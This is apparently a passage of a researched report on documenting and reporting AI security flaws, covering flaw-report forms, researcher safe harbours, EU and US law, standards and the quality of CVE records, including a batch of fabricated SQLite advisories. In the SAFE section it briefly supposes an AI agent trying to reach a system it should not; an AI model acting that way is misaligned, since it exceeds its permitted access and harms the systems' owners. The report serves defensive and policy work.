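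The second step is difficult because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Suppose a clinic reports 40 misread scans from portable scanners, and the model card states an error rate of 8%. If the clinic found them among 500 such scans, the error rate matches the card. If it found them among 200 scans chosen at random, the rate is 20%, and the chance of seeing so many errors if the true rate were 8% is less than one in a million. The 40 scans can therefore be strong evidence of a problem or no evidence at all, depending on how the clinic collected them.

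A supplier could avoid valid reports by promising very little in its card. Cattell and colleagues partly address this for general-purpose models by bringing a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, even if the supplier never intended it, but they don't say how many people are enough. The panel would also have to settle questions of fairness on which reasonable people disagree, and it probably couldn't force a supplier outside the scheme to act.

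### FLARE-AI and its single form

Even a supplier with a broad policy covers only its own products, so the researcher may have to report one fault many times. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

- Reporting channels are hard to find and don't explain clearly what happens next. Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports.
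- The systems accept different kinds of problem and classify them in incompatible ways.
- They ask for different information, and often omit details that a supplier needs.
- Recipients seldom pass reports on. There is little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same fault.
- Few systems advise people whose evidence may be illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse material that a model has generated.

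FLARE-AI is an open-source web form for reporting flaws. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities and doesn't accept a submission. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

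When the researcher names the image model, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, such as the model's supplier, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. She chooses which of them should get the report, and the program produces one machine-readable version for all of those. It is designed to send the report automatically or by email. She can also download the report and send it herself, in which case the program doesn't have to store it.

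The form is in use, but most of the delivery system isn't. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), the developers Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced a public demonstration on 1 July. At that stage, the system delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it gave the reporter a file and a list of where to send it. This may still save time, since Zhu and colleagues say that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

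Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, and their comments led to clearer wording and extra options. Nobody has yet shown that the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. A single form makes it easy to send a poor report to a dozen organisations, many of which already receive more reports than they can read. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the delivery system and that collections of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

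### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who attacks a model may breach the supplier's terms of service, and perhaps a law against unauthorised access, even if she only wants to help. Some suppliers therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others.

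HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. They also agree not to sue, to relax some terms of service, and to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim against her.

The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. If the hospital adopts it, the researcher can test the hospital's classifier, but to test an assistant that sends its text to another company's model, she may also need that company's permission. A private promise doesn't bind prosecutors, although written permission should make it harder to accuse her of breaking in.

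New laws have not filled this gap. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for security research that uses AI. The bills regulate developers, so they don't directly forbid such research. But a Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". A researcher who asks a model to help interpret a security scan can look a lot like an attacker, so a cautious developer might block her account.

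### The proposed US centre and its alternatives

Suppliers and deployers could also warn one another directly. Several industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which companies exchange warnings about attacks. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC devoted to AI security. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the task jointly to Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director's office and an AI standards centre within the Commerce Department.

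Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the AI information-sharing centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", and that a CISA official could give no completion date. It doesn't appear to have opened since. IT-ISAC, the existing centre for information technology companies, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the established centres should do this work.

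The government launched a different body, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that it brings together AI companies, security companies and critical infrastructure operators so that they don't duplicate work on vulnerabilities. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that it handles software vulnerabilities discovered by AI and discloses them through VINCE. Gold Eagle could therefore suit the upload bug if an AI tool found it in a widely used image server, but the image model's learned fault is outside its stated purpose.

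An industry proposal from August 2026, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), comes closer to covering such faults. It was published by more than 120 organisations in an alliance led by NVIDIA. Members would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, notify anyone affected and turn the lessons into tests and guidance for others. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that near misses would be the most valuable part. If an AI agent tries and fails to get into a system it shouldn't reach, there is no patch or CVE identifier to publish, so other companies never hear of it. The proposal was still a draft, and its backers had invited outsiders to help write the rules.

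Any such exchange also depends on whether companies think sharing is legally safe. A 2015 US law protects companies that share technical signs of an attack with one another or with the government. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress extended it only until 30 January 2026, according to the think tank FDD (2026). During the lapse, some companies said they would keep sharing, while others declined to commit. By mid-November 2026, the law was again close to expiry, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

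## What do laws and standards require to be documented?

Much of the record-keeping described so far is voluntary, but several laws now make parts of it compulsory. In the European Union, the main ones are the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the United States, California and New York have passed laws on the developers of the largest models. This is how they stand in November 2026:

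| Law | Who must comply | What they must write down | Who sees it | Applies from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers, who develop a system and market it or use it under their own name | Technical documentation, including tests and security measures | Authorities; users get instructions | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
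| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable general models | Adversarial tests, risks and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| CRA | Manufacturers of software and connected hardware | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents; later, a full security file | Response teams, authorities and affected users | 11 September 2026 for reports, 11 December 2027 for the rest | €15 million or 2.5% |
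| GDPR | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Impact assessments and evidence of compliance | Data protection authorities | 25 May 2018 | €20 million or 4%; half that for impact assessments |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A safety framework and incident reports | The public and a state office | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Much the same | The public and a state office | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |

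The European percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover. The limit is normally the higher figure, but the AI Act uses the lower one for small companies that provide high-risk systems.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed rules cover uses it calls high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. An X-ray classifier sold as a medical device normally counts as high-risk too. A hospital that buys one is a "deployer" and has lighter duties than the provider. A hospital that trains its own may be a provider, because the Act's definition includes putting a system into service under one's own name (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law).

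These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that date and postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second.

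The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires security measures to address, where appropriate, poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Most of these also appear in NIST's taxonomy. But the act uses "robustness" differently from machine learning researchers. In the act, it means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberately altered inputs come under cybersecurity. A supplier that reads only the robustness paragraph could easily miss the duty to consider altered scans.

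The article requires an "appropriate" level of protection but sets no legal limit on how often an attack may succeed. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Nolte's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with machine learning research.

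The provider has to prepare technical documentation before selling the system and keep it for ten years. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents. Those most useful for security are:

- the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions;
- any pre-trained systems the provider used, and how it changed them;
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it;
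- the test data, the measures of accuracy and robustness, and test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- the cybersecurity measures in place;
- changes during the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it after sale.

Annex IV would have helped the hospital trace the 300 tampered scans, since it covers both data and earlier models. It is much less specific about attacks. The item on cybersecurity measures is a single line, and the list doesn't include the number of attempts a tester made or the share that succeeded. GUBERNA, a Belgian institute for company directors, explains that providers must also assess the system's exposure to malicious attacks and document how their measures reduce the risk. A careful provider would include a full test record, but a few general paragraphs might satisfy the wording, at least until an authority asked for more.

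The hospital has no general right to see this file. But the instructions it receives must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, along with known circumstances that could affect that level. If the instructions describe the classifier only as "secure", the hospital should ask what the provider tested.

The list may still get shorter for medical devices. Osborne Clarke's copy includes a new paragraph that allows limits on some duties, including those on documentation and cybersecurity, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. Until then, a supplier of X-ray classifiers can't be sure which parts of the list it will need.

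Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents. The definition, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental-rights law. A researcher's discovery that altered scans fool a classifier isn't a serious incident if nobody has used the method.

### The most capable general-purpose models

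Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The small image model behind the hospital's classifier probably took far fewer.

Providers of models above the threshold must evaluate the model, including through documented adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model, including its weights, and the physical infrastructure it runs on. These duties began in August 2025, and the Omnibus's delay for high-risk systems doesn't affect them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also expands the AI Office's role in enforcement.

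The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to show how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign still has to meet Article 55 in some other way. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, providers should write a framework that explains how they manage risk, and a report on each model. They send both to the AI Office and publish a summary where this is needed to reduce systemic risk.

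The code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first report. A signatory must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights within five, a death within ten, and most other serious harm within fifteen. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that discovers a new jailbreak in its own tests doesn't have to file an incident report for that reason alone, but it should still record the test.

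### Security files and reports under the CRA

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to software and hardware that connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU. It doesn't single out AI. From December 2027, manufacturers must keep a cybersecurity risk assessment up to date and document the vulnerabilities they learn of, including those that outsiders report. They also need a bill of materials and a disclosure policy. They must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and keep the technical file for at least ten years.

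Authorities can demand the file, but it isn't public. A manufacturer that discovers a vulnerability in someone else's component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and share any fix it has written. A company that found a bug in a free model-serving program could therefore no longer repair its own copy without telling the program's maintainers.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance that the Commission adopted in July. Under the guidance, manufacturers should regularly check whether new threats call for different tests, rather than repeat the same tests unchanged at fixed intervals. For a classifier, this supports retesting when someone publishes a better attack, as well as after retraining.

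The duty to report started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and applies to products already on the market. It covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. Mondaq gives the example of an attacker who takes over the channel a manufacturer uses to send security updates. Using that channel to replace a model's weights would probably trigger the duty too.

Manufacturers submit reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission's page on the reporting rules, *Cyber Resilience Act*, explains that they address each report to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* reports that the site opened on the day the reporting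 duty began. Manufacturers have to fill in a web form for each event because the first version of the site can't accept reports directly from their software.

The CRA's article on fines isn't among the parts that apply early, so it seems authorities can't fine companies under it for late reports until December 2027. Even then, they can't fine small or very small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

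### An exploited bug in a model-serving product

Suppose a company sells the image server with the upload bug, and hospitals install it on their own computers. On Monday 2 November, a clinic tells the company about some strange files. The reporting periods don't start yet. The Commission's guidance, as Mondaq describes it, lets the manufacturer make a prompt initial assessment, and treats it as aware once it is reasonably certain that someone has exploited the vulnerability. The rest might go like this:

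| Date | What happens | What the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 November, 15:00 | Logs show that an intruder used the bug | Nothing yet, but the periods start |
| Wednesday 4 November, 15:00 | 24 hours have passed | An early warning, with the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| Friday 6 November, 15:00 | 72 hours have passed | The product, the general nature of the bug and the attack, and what the company and its users can do |
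| Friday 20 November | The company releases a patch | Nothing new |
| Friday 4 December | 14 days have passed since the patch | A final report on severity, impact, the fix and anything known about the attacker |

The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines both run from Tuesday afternoon, while the 14-day deadline depends on the fix. The wording is "corrective or mitigating measure", so the 14 days might start earlier if the company first tells customers how to switch off uploads. The company must also warn affected users about the bug and, where necessary, tell them what to do.

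Once a fix is available, ENISA adds a publicly known vulnerability to the European vulnerability database with the manufacturer's agreement. Under the act, a notification doesn't by itself increase the company's liability. This partly addresses suppliers' fear that a written record will be used against them, though the facts in the report could still matter in court.

The act treats a free open-source server differently. Orrick explains that software isn't normally on the market under the act if it is supplied free and not monetised in some other way. A company that builds the server into a paid product must still report exploitation of its own product. Organisations that support open-source projects, such as foundations, have lighter duties, and Help Net Security says their reporting duties begin in December 2027.

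### A model offered only as a remote service

Suppose the company stops selling the server and classifies scans only through its website. According to Orrick, software that users only access remotely is usually outside the CRA. If an intruder exploited the same upload bug, the company would have no duty to report it under this act.

The answer changes if hospitals install a program that sends scans to the company's own hosted classifier. The program can't do its job without the classifier, so the two count as one product under the CRA. If the program instead calls a model that another company designed and runs independently, the CRA doesn't cover that model.

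Remote services can still fall under other EU laws. NIS 2, a directive on network security, covers medium-sized and large cloud providers. The AI Act can also apply, since European Commission documentation rules mention systems offered through APIs. But neither law requires a report for every vulnerability that would trigger one under the CRA.

### A weakness with no known exploitation

A researcher might discover that a general image model sold for customers to install mislabels slightly altered images, and report this to the supplier. Without evidence that a criminal has used the method, the supplier doesn't have to notify a CSIRT or ENISA, however easy the attack is. According to Mondaq, even an unpatched vulnerability that the manufacturer didn't previously know about doesn't trigger the duty to notify without evidence of malicious exploitation.

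From December 2027, though, the supplier will have to document the finding if it is a vulnerability. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include a learned fault. So the supplier couldn't leave the finding out of its file just because a CNA had refused to assign it a CVE identifier. The supplier could also report the fault voluntarily, but ENISA's website doesn't yet accept voluntary reports.

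The evidence requirement keeps authorities from receiving thousands of reports of theoretical problems, but it probably works less well for learned faults than for ordinary bugs. An intruder who exploits the upload bug leaves a file in the wrong place, whereas an altered scan looks like any other scan and produces a normal-looking answer. Exploitation could go unreported for years because nobody recognised it.

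If a malicious attack does come to light when no patch exists, the supplier must still submit the 24-hour and 72-hour reports. But the 14 days for the final report don't start until the supplier has a correction or mitigation to offer.

### Products covered by both acts

A program that employers install on their own computers to rank job applicants can fall under both the AI Act and the CRA. The two acts' requirements for such a program take effect nine days apart in December 2027.

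The CRA lets the manufacturer avoid proving cybersecurity compliance twice. A program is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the program and the manufacturer's procedures meet the CRA's essential requirements, and if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection that Article 15 requires. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says that this gives technical content to an open-ended term in the AI Act. The manufacturer still needs separate evidence for Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

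The AI Act's conformity assessment usually applies, and the manufacturer may put the AI Act and CRA risk assessments in one document. For some products that the CRA calls important or critical, the CRA's own procedure applies to the cybersecurity part.

This arrangement could leave a gap if a manufacturer checks only passwords, updates and other ordinary controls. A recital to the AI Act says that the risk assessment should also consider attacks specific to AI, including poisoning and adversarial attacks. Recitals explain a law but don't create separate duties, so the practical effect will depend largely on the technical standards and on what assessors ask to see. Orrick reports that the Commission may publish guidance on how the two acts interact.

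The supplier of an X-ray classifier can't use this arrangement, because the CRA excludes products covered by the EU's medical device regulation. The supplier must follow the security rules for medical devices and, from August 2028, whatever AI Act requirements for those devices remain. A general image server in the same hospital can still come under the CRA.

### Evidence that a model is anonymous

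The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. A hospital that trains a classifier on thousands of patients' scans almost certainly needs one. The assessment must describe how the hospital uses the scans, why this is necessary, the risks to patients, and the measures that reduce them. Those risks should include membership inference, for which the hospital's register records a test. If the remaining risk is high, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before it starts using the scans.

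The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a supplier has a strong reason to call its finished model anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because its weights are only numbers.

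For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of queries revealing such data, even by accident, must both be insignificant for every person in the training data. The Board considers all the means that the supplier or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they need and the available technology. A model built to imitate one person's voice can't count as anonymous, because its purpose is to reproduce something about that person.

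The hospital's invented record shows how demanding the Board's test is. After the hospital added clipping and noise, nearly all of the attack's flags in the earlier example would have been wrong, so the average patient faced little risk. But the test applies to every patient, including those with rare conditions, who are more exposed. The hospital would have to assess the risk to those patients separately before claiming that the model was anonymous, and it might well decide not to make the claim.

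EDPB guidance says that authorities should ideally look for these documents:

- the impact assessment, or the reasons for deciding that none was necessary, and any advice from the data protection officer;
- the threat model, the risk assessment and the measures taken for each source of training data;
- technical measures at every later stage of the model's life;
- evidence of theoretical resistance to attacks, such as an analysis of how the number of weights compares with the amount of training data;
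- test reports that say who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results;
- what the supplier told deployers and patients about the remaining risk.

The tests could cover attacks such as membership inference, reconstruction and repetition of training data. The Board accepts that a successful test is evidence only about the attacks it includes. It also says authorities may expect different levels of testing for a model on the public web and one that only employees can use. Limiting queries and hiding confidence scores aren't enough by themselves, because the assessment must also consider someone with direct access to the model.

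The opinion mentions differential privacy as one way to reduce the risk but doesn't name an acceptable ε. NIST SP 800-226 is more helpful for checking a differential privacy guarantee. A supplier can have every document on the Board's list and still fail.

An authority can conclude that the supplier has broken the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance if the evidence doesn't convince it that the measures were effective. Poor records can therefore be a violation even if nobody has extracted a patient's data. The law firm CMS notes in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* that if developers trained a model unlawfully, authorities might impose a fine, restrict the use of data, or order them to delete the dataset or retrain the model.

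These findings can also affect customers. A hospital that deploys a supplier's model containing personal data should check whether the supplier obtained that data lawfully, and check more closely if the deployment is riskier. If the supplier has really made the model anonymous, its earlier violation shouldn't make the hospital's use unlawful. The hospital therefore has good reason to ask for evidence that the model is anonymous.

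### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or inform an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

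The definition of an incident is narrow and covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. Europe's code of practice would require a signatory to report the theft within five days even if no one was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act has similar aims but sets a general deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Neither law would make a hospital document its X-ray classifier or require a report for the upload bug. If an intruder copies the scans, the hospital may have to notify patients under data breach laws, which apply whether or not it uses AI.

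### A voluntary standard and two drafts

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published EN 304 223, a baseline security standard for AI. It is based on a British government code and covers a system from design to disposal. Unlike Annex IV, it deals specifically with security records. Developers must keep an audit trail of the system's design and maintenance plans, publish a way to report vulnerabilities, and release hashes of any model components they share. The standard also recommends recording the sources of training data, possible failures and changes to a system's prompts.

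EN 304 223 is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, and ETSI can't fine anyone for not following it. Following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act, as a harmonised standard written for that purpose and listed in the EU's Official Journal would. A provider can still use it as evidence, because Annex IV requires providers who don't apply harmonised standards to describe how they meet the Act's requirements and list other relevant standards. A hospital could also require it in a purchase contract, which would let the hospital see documents that the law reserves for authorities.

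NIST's two projects are less advanced. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The comment period closed in January 2026. According to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), discussions that month would inform the next draft. Participants wanted consistent terms, more specific guidance and a profile that wouldn't change too often.

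The other project adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI. Each adaptation, called an overlay, would specify which controls an organisation should apply to assets such as training data and weights. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned overlays for five uses: language-model assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The overlay for predictive systems would suit the X-ray classifier best, but in October 2026 the project page still had only an annotated outline of it, dated January.

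Neither draft binds a hospital or supplier. US federal agencies already must use SP 800-53 for their own systems, so the finished overlays will probably matter more to them and their contractors than the profile does.

The overlays used to be called COSAiS, for "Securing AI Systems". NIST renamed them on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST didn't change documents it had already issued, so anyone looking for the overlays has to search under both names.

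## How complete and accurate are public vulnerability records?

A law can make a supplier report a vulnerability, but the hospital benefits only if its software can use the resulting public record. Suppose the hospital trains its classifier on a server with PyTorch 2.5.1, which has the faulty loader. Every night a scanner compares the packages on the server with new CVE records. To detect the faulty loader, it needs a record with a product name it can match and a range of affected versions. The name may not match, because Python's package tools list PyTorch as "torch". If the scanner finds a match, it uses the severity score to rank the vulnerability on the staff's list.

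| Problem with the record | What the scanner does | What happens at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| It appears late | Reports nothing until then | Staff keep running the vulnerable version |
| It has no machine-readable product name | Finds no match | Staff may never hear of the vulnerability |
| Its version range is too narrow | Treats an affected version as safe | Staff leave that version in place |
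| Its version range is too wide | Raises a false alarm | Staff waste time and trust the scanner less |
| It has no severity score | Finds a match but can't rank it | The fix may wait behind less urgent ones |
| Someone invented the vulnerability | Reports a fault that doesn't exist | Staff look for a patch that doesn't exist either |

Missing product data is especially dangerous because the nightly report looks the same whether the server is safe or the scanner couldn't read the record. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat blamed inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers for many such problems. Olandt recommended package URLs (PURLs), which identify a package by where it comes from. The PURL for this library would contain the PyPI repository, the name "torch" and the version, so the scanner wouldn't have to infer that "torch" and "PyTorch" are the same library.

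### More than 100,000 records in a year

Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that more than 67,000 CVE records had appeared in 2026 by 18 September, and that the site CVEForecast projected 96,000 for the whole year. By mid-November, the total had already passed that projection. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives counts of 97,664 from the site CVE.ICU and 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck. The total for 2025 was 48,150.

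Up to 18 September, the average was about 257 records a day. If CVE.ICU's count is comparable with the September count, the average over the next eight weeks was about 540 a day. At that rate, the year's total would be about 123,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports that FIRST's February forecast had a median of 59,427 and a 90% range with an upper limit of 117,673.

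AI-assisted discovery is probably the largest cause. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says it drives "a majority of what we're seeing", though he gives no breakdown and his company sells vulnerability data. Suppliers' figures also suggest this. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 vulnerabilities in a recent Chrome update, 401 of which it had found itself, compared with 11 fixed in the equivalent update a year earlier. The AI companies' direct share seems small. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, so most AI-assisted discoveries must come from other people using such tools.

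Some of the growth in CVE records comes from GitHub and VulnCheck expanding their cataloguing and adding records for old vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). This raises the 2026 total without increasing risk. There is also more software, and many open-source projects are getting serious scrutiny for the first time. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) therefore warns against reading the rise as a decline in software quality.

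Nobody seems to have measured how much each cause contributes. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security looked for an AI effect in the publication figures of individual CNAs and told the July forum that he saw signs of recent growth. He added that a finding becomes a CVE record only after people have reviewed and coordinated it. The count therefore depends partly on how many people are working, and Help Net Security notes that dips are often due to holidays.

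Even 100,000 vulnerability records omit many flaws. AI assistants now write small programs on demand, and flaws in these programs may never enter any catalogue. If a doctor asks an assistant for a script that sorts medical images, the hospital's vulnerability scanner has no record to compare it with.

### Machine learning software and the NVD's priorities

The NVD's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records with product and severity data in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but NIST says they still couldn't keep up. In April 2026, they stopped trying to enrich every record, and new records outside the priority groups now get the label "Lowest Priority".

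NIST also moved every backlogged NVD record published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. The backlog had been growing since early 2024. Analysts now recheck an enriched record only when they know of a change that matters, rather than whenever it changes. If a supplier discovers that more versions are affected, the NVD's product data may stay out of date until somebody points this out.

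No priority group specifically covers machine learning, so a library has to qualify in some other way. NIST processes exploited vulnerabilities fastest, with a target of one business day according to AlgeriaTech's *What NIST actually changed*, but a library's vulnerability qualifies only after attacks have begun. PyTorch probably counts as software the federal government uses, since at least one agency is likely to use it. "Critical software" covers products with elevated privileges, control over networks or access to sensitive data. A training library normally has only the privileges of the person who runs it. It does read patients' scans, but so does any program that opens a scan, and NIST probably did not mean to include all of those. A model server that runs with administrator rights is more likely to qualify.

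On this reading, most of the popular frameworks fall within the priority groups, but a small library that decodes X-ray files doesn't until someone attacks it. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss high-impact vulnerabilities. The hospital can ask for enrichment only if it already knows about the record its scanner failed to match.

A scanner can use databases other than the NVD. The GitHub Advisory Database and OSV both have entries for PyTorch's loader, and a scanner that reads them can often match a package directly. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7, quoted in IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), advises businesses to combine several sources and not to treat any one database as the truth. This helps more with missing data than with false data, which can spread from one database to the next.

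### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

In late July 2026, dozens of new CVE records described serious vulnerabilities in SQLite, a small database that usually comes with Python, so it is on most machine learning servers. Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, traced the records to a new GitHub account with 55 advisories (*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, 2026). Berger concluded that 54 of the advisories were fabricated and that the other described a real bug with unverified details.

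Berger compared six of the SQLite records with the source code and ran each record's sample attack on official versions of the program. None of the attacks triggered the claimed fault. One record attributed the fault to a function that SQLite's developers added two years after the version it named. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines. A third described a fix in version 3.51.3, but the file in question hadn't changed in that version. Berger also ran the advisories through a detector of AI-written text. The detector's results are much weaker evidence, because such detectors make mistakes and people also use language models to write up real bugs.

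The fakes got through because each organisation relied on the one before it:

1. MITRE assigned the identifiers. Berger says that its public request form doesn't verify who is asking and lets anyone propose a severity score.
2. MITRE didn't contact SQLite's developers, according to their leader, Richard Hipp (Hipp (2026), in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*).
3. The NVD and CISA's own enrichment service both rated vulnerabilities in the batch as critical. Red Hat at first gave one of them 10.0, the highest possible score.

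No step required anyone to reproduce the bug. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) explains that CNAs that assign identifiers for other people's code mostly work on an honour system. They often lack the money, software or technical details to check a claim.

Berger mainly blames the NVD for doing less detailed analysis since February 2024. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the six records did have machine-readable product data, which named SQLite 3.41.0. That data made the fake records more harmful, since a scanner could match them to real servers. An AI agent that repairs software automatically might then have tried to patch a function that wasn't there.

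The correction was fairly quick. Red Hat lowered its score for a nonexistent bug from 10.0 to 7.6, which was still high. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, and Hipp confirmed on 4 August that the fakes were gone. If MITRE did reject the whole batch, the one real bug also lost its identifier.

SQLite is famous, though, and several companies were soon checking the claims. A false record about an obscure imaging library could survive for years. Fifty-four records are only about 0.05% of the year's total, but that counts only the ones somebody caught. When a user suggested that SQLite's developers become a CNA, which could give them control over future records, Hipp replied that he already had enough process in his life.

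### Repairs and their critics

A simple check would have caught some of the fake reports. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, told the July forum about MINT, a tool in development that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist. It also assesses the report's quality and severity for a person to review. The tool would make reports harder to fabricate, but a more careful forger could still cite real lines of code.

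CISA's broader response is a framework, published on 22 September, for what it calls the CVE Program's "quality era". The framework divides quality into governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. It suggests measures such as the share of records that meet defined criteria and how often records need correcting after publication but, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, sets no targets or deadlines for them. The correction rate will also be hard to interpret, because it rises both when CNAs publish more mistakes and when they become more willing to fix them.

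Critics quoted by IT Pro mostly welcome the aim. Cian Heasley of the consultancy Acumen Cyber objects that there is nothing yet to measure CISA's progress against. Eylam Milner, whose company Echo is a CNA, wants clearer ownership and enforcement, and says some vulnerabilities get an identifier almost immediately while others wait for months. McKee worries about funding. The contract that pays for the program almost lapsed in April 2025, and better records won't help if the whole system depends on one funder.

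A separate draft could make up for some of the framework's vagueness. The CVE Consumer Working Group's *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework* starts from the tasks people perform with CVE data, lists the data problems that can hinder those tasks, and defines a computable measure for each problem. This approach suits tasks such as matching a record to an installed library.

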